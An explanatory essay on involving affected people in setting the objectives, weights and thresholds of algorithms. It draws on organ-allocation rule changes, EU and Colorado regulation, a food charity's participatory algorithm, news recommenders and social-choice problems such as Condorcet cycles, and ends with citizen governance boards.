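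Even a good rule can fail in practice if the records it depends on are missing. Since July 2022, transplant centres have had to recalculate Black patients' waiting time without an old race adjustment in the kidney function test. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible patients at one hospital got back an average of 2.7 years, but 104 others lacked the necessary laboratory records.

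Kidney allocation is also an easier case than a feed, because UNOS made no extra profit from favouring one group of patients, whereas a platform earns money from the engagement that commenters might ask it to give up.

### Raising one weight in the lung score

The same network recently changed a single weight, as a platform might. Each lung candidate has a score, and 10% of the available points depended on how easily the organ could reach the patient. In October 2025 the responsible federal agency reported that more organs were going to patients out of ranked order, and linked the rise to the lung score.

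On 20 November the board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight to 15% as an emergency measure. The other parts shrank accordingly. Survival on the waiting list, for instance, fell from 25% of the points to about 23.6%. The minutes in OPTN (2025) record that the expert lung committee was uneasy because the problem was already shrinking and there had been little time for modelling. The committee told the board that, if it had to act, 15% was the most responsible choice. In the models, weights above 15% were associated with more deaths on the waiting list.

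The emergency measure came with safeguards that a platform could copy. The network had to invite comments within six months of the change taking effect, and the new weight expires after twelve months unless the board completes the normal process. In a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the University of Minnesota's transplant programme warned of harm to children, short patients and others who are hard to match. But the new weight was already being used to allocate lungs, and comments made after a change can help fix a mistake only for later patients.

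Many of the comments shared the same text. The Lung Transplant Foundation offered a one-minute letter template and said that nearly 350 people had used its platform to comment. These people have a great deal at stake, and a template spares a sick person an hour of writing. The number of letters shows how strongly patients feel, but one good answer can address all the identical ones.

Requiring a company to answer arguments instead of counting comments is also the best protection against machine-written comments. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of about 22 million comments on a federal plan for internet regulation were fake and that one college student had submitted over 7.7 million of them. A threshold like Facebook's 7,000 comments would now be easy to reach with a language model. If the company has to answer arguments, a million copies of one argument give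 it more to read but don't strengthen the argument. Invented experiences are harder to handle, because a false story about a refused loan looks like evidence. The company or the reviewer would have to check such stories before relying on them.

### What the law requires now

The EU's Digital Services Act contains parts of this procedure. Article 27 requires platforms to list the main parameters of their recommender systems and explain why some matter more than others. A company could probably comply by saying that it favours posts likely to start conversations, without publishing the weight it gives to each parameter.

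Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess each year whether their systems add to certain risks, such as harm to elections, public health or children. They must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, for example by testing and adapting their recommender systems.

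A change like Facebook's in 2018 would probably need an assessment in advance. But a platform publishes its assessment only after an outside audit, so the public may read it long after the change. The Act's preamble encourages platforms to consult affected groups where appropriate, but no article requires them to publish a proposed weight or answer comments on it.

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. In June 2025 it made commitments by the shopping site AliExpress binding, including some on the transparency of its recommender systems. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, not for ranking. In January 2026 it extended its investigation of X's recommender systems to cover the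 move to ranking with Grok. The following month it preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risks of addictive design, including its highly personalised recommendations.

Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions covers scores used to make decisions in areas such as lending and employment. It gives people who get a bad outcome an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data and, in some cases, a human review. The state asked for early comments in July, published proposed rules on 11 August and planned a hearing for October. The rules are due to take effect with the law on 1 January 2027.

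Colorado's proposal, which went through ordinary notice and comment, offered two definitions of when software "materially influences" a decision. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) preferred the narrower definition and objected that naming every data source would expose trade secrets. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and two allies wanted the rules to require risk assessments before companies use such software.

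All of them were commenting on the state's rules. A lender that moves its cutoff from 10% to 15% doesn't have to publish the change in advance or consult anyone. The Chamber suggested listing "threshold-based eligibility checks" among the tools that generally wouldn't count as influencing a decision. So a borrower in Colorado could help define "materially influence" but would have no say in the threshold a bank used to refuse her.

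### When a reply is more than a courtesy

More than 20 patient groups signed a letter asking the transplant network to explain the lung change. The Lung Transplant Foundation reported that the network had confirmed receiving the letter but had not answered it. A platform could also acknowledge comments on a model change without answering them, even if it received a million.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, ask what the public needs to challenge a company's decisions about AI rather than only advise on them. They start with the ability to organise. A group can hire a statistician to interpret test results that one user could do little with. But most existing appeals handle one person's complaint at a time, and companies can punish users who act together. Reddit, for example, removed volunteer moderators who had closed their forums to protest against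 new charges.

Relying on people to organise also favours those who are already organised. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) that American agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted. Cohen and Suzor report that platforms likewise give more attention to groups that bring in revenue. Unlike the newspaper editor, a large advertiser can pay someone to answer every notice, so a fair procedure would probably have to cover some groups' costs.

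Cohen and Suzor also want power divided among several partly independent bodies that check one another. A reviewer the company can dismiss is a weak check. Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after Musk bought the company, and Facebook decided what its Oversight Board could review. A law could protect the reviewer's job and budget, and let groups of users ask for a review.

Finally, the public needs information that the company doesn't control. If a platform runs every test and picks every measure, its critics can argue only about the figures it chose to publish. A separate non-profit ran the kidney simulations, so people on all sides could use the same numbers. For feeds, outside researchers would need enough access to make their own comparison of the old and new weights.

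These conditions make it possible to tell a real answer from a polite one like "We value your feedback," which would fit any comment on any proposal. The newspaper editor can have someone check an answer like "We chose 15 because friends' posts gained only 1% at a weight of 5," and if the figure is wrong, the reviewer has grounds to send the decision back.

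## Setting objectives with the people affected

Notice and comment lets people respond to a company's plan. By the time the newspaper editor hears that the weight on comments might rise to 15, the company has already decided to rank posts by engagement, and the editor can only argue about the details. Participatory objective-setting involves affected people earlier, so that they help choose the objective, weights or threshold.

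How much power participants get varies a lot. Suppose a social network wants a weight of 15 and the participants it invites want 5.

| Form | What participants do | Weight if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Answer a survey or attend a meeting | Whatever the company decides after hearing them |
| Co-design | Work with engineers on what to measure and how much it should count | Often a compromise, though the company can refuse to launch it |
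| Binding choice | Decide by a procedure the company has to follow | 5 |

Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people about meaningful feedback, but this was consultation, since the company decided what to do with the answers. That is the usual pattern. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers that describe their approach as participatory and found that most projects asked people about particular details but didn't let them make the key design decisions.

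### A food charity's algorithm

One of the fullest attempts to set objectives with the people affected took place at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. When a shop or school has food about to expire, it calls the charity. A dispatcher picks an organisation to receive the food, such as a food pantry or shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place. Dispatchers tended to choose organisations they remembered from recent deliveries, and 20% of the organisations ended up with 70% of the donations.

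The charity wanted software to help decide where to send donated food, but someone had to choose what the software should favour. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the poorest areas may get less. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year working on this choice with 23 participants from the charity's staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations.

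The researchers first picked eight factors that people had often mentioned in earlier interviews and for which good data existed. The factors included travel time, the poverty rate in the area, and how long an organisation had gone without a donation.

Each participant then answered 40 to 50 questions about pairs of imaginary organisations. For example, one might be ten minutes away in a comfortable area and the other half an hour away in a poor one. Software used the answers to estimate how much each factor mattered to that person and produced a personal scoring formula, much like the one that ranks a feed. Fifteen participants also wrote a formula by hand, looked at where the two gave different results, and chose between them. Ten chose the software's formula and five chose the one they had written.

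What people seem to value can depend on how a researcher asks them. One employee wrote a formula that favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs of options, her answers favoured short drives. She found the formula appealing but idealistic, and chose the priorities reflected in her answers instead.

The last step was to combine the formulas. For each donation, every participant's formula ranks all the organisations that could take it, and the software adds up the rankings with a Borda count. If there are *m* options, a first place earns *m* − 1 points, a second place *m* − 2, and so on down to zero. In an example from *WeBuildAI*, one voter ranks three options A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. Option A gets 2 points, B gets 3 and C gets 1, so B wins.

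The participants' votes had different weights. Almost all of them thought influence should depend on role, and their average proposal gave 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to the recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three employees took part, so each had about 15% of the vote, while each of the eight people from recipient organisations had 3%. The software shows the dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring organisations and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final choice.

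### What changed, and for whom

Lee and colleagues ran the combined formulas on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared the results with what dispatchers had done. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Combined formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (Gini index) | 68 | 42 |
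| Share going to the half of organisations that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation using past donations, food went to more organisations and to poorer areas, without longer drives. Real organisations might have turned some of the food down.

The comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from participation. The baseline was busy people working from memory, and picking organisations at random produced an even lower Gini index of 32. The staff's own formulas gave a lot of weight to how long an organisation had gone without food, so an algorithm the staff designed alone might have spread donations about as well. Running the same donations through the three employees' formulas would have helped show what the other twenty participants added.

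The effects on the participants are clearer. All of them said that including several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer, although they may have been polite to researchers they had worked with for a year. Employees discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour larger organisations. One had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives and learned that many didn't.

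One volunteer came to trust the charity less because she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. I count that in favour of the process, since she learned something she could challenge the staff about.

The people who ate the donated food had no formula of their own. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how donations worked.

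Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a score since 2016 to help screen calls about possible child abuse or neglect. The county presented its development process as a model of responsible practice and reported three meetings with "key external stakeholders". According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), the stakeholders the county named were officials, caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Concerns that researchers heard from affected families appear nowhere in the official design record. That research came out three years after the launch, but the designers could have asked families themselves.

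### Feeds and news rankings

Users of recommender systems rarely have as much say as the charity's volunteers had. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, describe how companies usually build these systems. Designers test an idea on old data, then try it on users and count clicks or purchases. Users take part mainly as evaluators, often without knowing it. Someone who dislikes both versions in an A/B test can't say so, because the test records only what she does.

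Ekstrand and colleagues want users, creators and other affected people to help decide what a recommender is for and how to tell whether it works. They don't report a trial of this approach, and they note that the field has few practical examples of building a wide range of people's values into a design.

The Dutch public broadcaster NPO already uses audience ratings in a working recommender. According to *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025), NPO uses a mobile app to ask thousands of people a day about the public value of what they have watched, and it uses their answers as a weight in the ranking. Viewers therefore influence the ranking, but they rate only individual programmes, and NPO decides how much the ratings count.

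Meese and Herbertson propose surveying a representative sample of Australians, not just people who chose to watch something. Respondents would rate how important articles from News.com.au are to them and to the public. A model would then predict ratings for other articles from features of the headline, such as how emotional it is and how many people look up the names in it on Wikipedia. A news site could use the predictions to re-rank its stories.

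They published the plan before running the survey. The prediction step looks difficult because a headline about an official taking bribes may be as emotional as one about a couple's divorce, and the names in both may be equally unknown.

Users could also vote on the ranking itself. In *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) propose a "daily algorithm ballot". In the morning, a user might choose "local news" over "viral posts". By midday, the platform would announce the region's result, for instance 30% more local news and 20% less viral content, and adjust every feed there for 24 hours. Each person's follows and interests would still affect what they see.

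This is only a proposal. Cheng and colleagues expect low turnout and attempts at manipulation, so they suggest a one-tap ballot at the top of the feed, limited to verified accounts. Turnout would probably be higher than in Facebook's votes, which asked people to compare long legal documents. But the platform would still write the question and decide what the answer meant. If 60% of voters chose local news, an engineer still wouldn't know whether to raise it by 3% or 30%.

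In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a committee of citizens set terms for an algorithm that divides a budget between projects. They defined the kinds of impact that projects should have and helped decide how much each kind should count. Their definitions became parameters that helped determine which projects got money. Each participant then got a receipt showing how the algorithm had spent their share of a virtual budget. This process is much closer to a binding choice than a survey is, but the organisers of a funding round don't lose advertising revenue if citizens choose something unexpected.

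Developers of language models have asked for public input too. Anthropic trains its models partly on written principles that it calls a constitution. In 2023 the company and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles, and trained an experimental model on the results. Anthropic kept the final say over its products. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it reported adding one principle from this research, about respect for disability rights. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), Abiri objects that a company writing such a document makes political choices on the public's behalf, and proposes, as a thought experiment, that citizens draft a constitution for all the leading models used in their country. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes systems built from many people's contributed models and suggests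 that a Borda count, a form of ranked voting, could combine those models' choices. The researchers ran the systems themselves and did not test collective governance.

### Why combining views is hard

A company that wanted to follow its users' wishes would still need a way to turn millions of opinions into one setting. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) notes that research on participation seldom explains this step, and that planners who collect a lot of public input usually fall back on their professional judgement.

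Sometimes the public has no clear collective preference. Suppose three equally large groups of users rank three possible objectives for a feed: engagement, accuracy (favouring reliable posts) and diversity (showing a range of viewpoints).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Engagement | Accuracy | Diversity |
| Group 2 | Accuracy | Diversity | Engagement |
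| Group 3 | Diversity | Engagement | Accuracy |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer engagement to accuracy. Groups 1 and 2 prefer accuracy to diversity. Groups 2 and 3 prefer diversity to engagement. So whichever objective the company adopts, two-thirds of its users would prefer the same alternative. The French philosopher Condorcet described cycles of majority preference like this one in 1785.

If the company holds the vote in rounds, it can choose the winner by choosing the order. If the first round is accuracy against diversity, accuracy wins but then loses to engagement. If the first round is engagement against accuracy, diversity wins in the end. A Borda count doesn't produce a winner because all three objectives get the same number of points.

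Another weakness of Borda counts is that adding an option with no chance of winning can change the result. Suppose three members of a five-person panel prefer accuracy to engagement and the other two prefer engagement. Accuracy wins by 3 points to 2. The company then adds watch time to the ballot, and all five members rank it just below engagement. The first three now rank accuracy, engagement, watch time, and the other two rank engagement, watch time, accuracy. Engagement wins by 7 points to accuracy's 6, although nobody has changed their preference between the two.

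Lee and colleagues think that participants could hardly manipulate the charity's algorithm, since each formula affects many donations that nobody can predict. That seems right, but whoever draws up the list of options could manipulate it more easily. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* makes the related argument that software assigning pupils to schools based on individual preferences may hold back social justice. Parents can rank five bad schools but get no chance to say that the city needs a better one.

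Numbers can be easier to combine than rankings. Suppose five people propose weights of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 for comments. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 5. If the person who wants 8 claims to want 23, the mean rises to 8, the weight she wants. The median stays at 5, however high a number she names. She could move it only by naming a number below 5, which would take the result further from what she wants.

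The median has limits too. If three people each have 100 points to divide among likes, comments and shares, and each puts all 100 on a different action, the median for every action is zero, so the feed has no formula. The median also doesn't account for how much is at stake for each person, so a majority that slightly prefers more weight on comments can outvote disabled users who find typing painful.

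### What to ask of a method

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, use it to describe properties that people could demand of an AI system that takes their views into account:

- **Anonymity:** the system gives everyone's views the same weight, whoever they are.
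- **Participation:** stating your view never gets you a worse result than staying silent.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers one possible result to another, the system doesn't choose the other.
- **Majority:** the same holds if more than half prefer it.
- **Pareto efficiency:** the system doesn't choose a result if another would be better for someone and worse for nobody.
- **Proportionality:** a group that makes up 10% of those affected can influence at least 10% of the decisions.

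Some of these properties can be impossible to satisfy. In the cycle of engagement, accuracy and diversity, any choice violates the majority condition. Bachmann and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how often a system violates each property, without expecting perfection. They also recommend using medians to choose thresholds.

They point out that a company can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone equally. People may not want anonymity either, and the charity's participants rejected it when they gave the staff extra votes. Proportionality looks more useful for feeds, which have many places to fill. If a tenth of users care most about local news, a feed could give local news a tenth of its top places. Under majority rule, those users might lose every time.

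Bachmann and colleagues count everyone whom a system affects as a stakeholder, which can mean the whole public. They exclude the company because its role is to decide what the system does. At the food charity, by contrast, the organisation in charge had the largest vote. Bachmann and colleagues don't settle how to identify the people affected in a particular case. They suggest that a council with expert advice could decide how much each group's views should count, but this leaves open who would choose the council.

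### Citizen Boards of Governance

Aytac's *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* (2024) proposes choosing such a body by lottery and giving it power over the company. The proposal covers the largest social networks and search engines. It starts from the idea that no political, social or economic elite should control how public opinion forms.

Aytac thinks ordinary state regulation fails this test because politicians would control the channels through which citizens criticise them. Breaking up the big platforms would still leave executives in charge, and people could reach fewer of their fellow citizens on the smaller networks. Letting users buy their own ranking algorithms would spread power more widely, but Aytac fears it would also split the public into separate conversations. That last argument seems weaker, since personalised feeds already show people different posts.

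Under Aytac's plan, each large platform would have a 51-member Citizen Board of Governance in each country. Organisers would draw the members at random and balance the group to reflect the population and the platform's users. Members would serve for three years, with a third leaving each year, and would be paid enough that people who aren't rich could serve. Aytac admits that 51 people can't represent a country precisely. In a purely random draw, a group that makes up 2% of the population would get one seat on average, but more than a third of the time it would get none.

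The board could supervise what the company's directors do with their algorithms, freeze one already in use, or veto a new one. It could also commission a new algorithm from a university or from the company's own engineers, and the directors would have to cooperate. The company and the public would share the cost.

The board would have to explain its decisions at public hearings. Courts could check whether a decision really concerned democratic communication and respected free speech and discrimination law, but they could not overturn it just because they thought it bad for democracy.

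Most members would know little about software, so ten experts would train and advise them. To stop one political side from controlling the advice, each of the country's ten largest parties would appoint one expert. In the United States, the Republicans and the Democrats would appoint one expert each, and parties with very few voters would appoint the other eight.

The board could also hold adversarial hearings, in which experts with opposing views question each other. If Facebook's engineers said a ranking was accurate, a rival expert could ask what it predicts accurately and whose posts lose reach as a result, and members could judge who gave the better answers. Each term would begin with a hearing on what the board should work on. Campaign groups that collected enough signatures could send speakers, and the board would have to explain how its plans relate to what the speakers said.

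Aytac answers several objections:

- **Experts would really be in charge.** Members can't check code, but they can check results, such as whether a filter wrongly removes more posts from one group than from another.
- **Some algorithms are too complex for anyone to explain.** Company directors and regulators have the same problem, and a board could decide how much complexity to accept.
- **Companies exist to make money for shareholders.** Legal scholars disagree about this, and the law could treat companies with so much influence over public debate as a special case.
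- **Nobody elected the board.** It would take power from executives whom nobody elected either, and not from a parliament.

The last answer shows that a board would be more accountable than Zuckerberg is, but not that it would have the right to govern. A better argument available to Aytac is that a legislature would have to create the boards, which would give them some of the authorisation that Facebook's Oversight Board lacks.

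The state would also keep more influence than Aytac's criticism of regulation suggests, since legislators could change the boards' powers and parties would choose the experts. In the United States, a public body with a veto over feeds would probably face the same First Amendment challenge as the Texas law.

### Democracy without politics

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han criticise the general enthusiasm for randomly selected panels. They think supporters of these panels hope for "democracy without politics", in which people put their interests aside and reason their way to a sensible answer together. Farrell and Han argue that democracy depends on lasting groups, such as parties, movements and civic associations, which compete and bargain, and which accept defeat because they may win next time. They use the kidney formula as an example of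 how years of argument turned doctors, patients and donors' families into a community that could accept a compromise.

Another is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centres and child-care providers. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some members were furious and others approved. The coalition survived because its leaders had met regularly for years and knew how to bargain with one another. The next year it helped pass a large package of social legislation. Strangers who had met for a few weekends would have had much less to hold them together.

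This criticism applies most clearly to a panel that meets once and disbands. Aytac's boards would last longer, and their hearings would give organised groups a place to argue. Farrell and Han accept that longer-lasting assemblies would probably work better and that citizens' juries can play a supporting role.

Board members chosen by lottery have no organisation to support them. If Facebook lobbied a legislature to weaken the boards, publishers and campaign groups could defend them more effectively than the members could, yet Aytac would let those groups speak at hearings but not vote. Giving them seats would make the boards harder to abolish, but the best-organised groups might take over.

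### When the company can say no

The food charity's dispatcher could still overrule the participants' formulas. This power matters less at a charity whose staff and volunteers broadly want the same thing than at a platform whose users may ask it to give up revenue.

A company that asks for people's views but remains free to ignore them has not shared its power to decide, though it may have given them some influence. If the network publishes the panel's proposal of 5 and then chooses 15, critics can ask why, and the company may lose some trust. The consultation is only market research if the company keeps the proposal to itself.

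To share the decision, the company would have to commit itself before it knew the panel's answer. It could promise, for example, to use the panel's median weight for a year unless an independent reviewer accepted its reasons for refusing. A contract or law would also have to back the promise, since Facebook abolished its user votes once they became inconvenient.

People who take part have a practical reason to want such a promise. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without visible results can cause "participation fatigue". At the food charity, fifteen people completed every individual session for $10 an hour, and they could see their own formulas affecting the recommendations. A platform that asks for the same effort and then launches the weight it wanted all along will probably find it harder to recruit a second panel.
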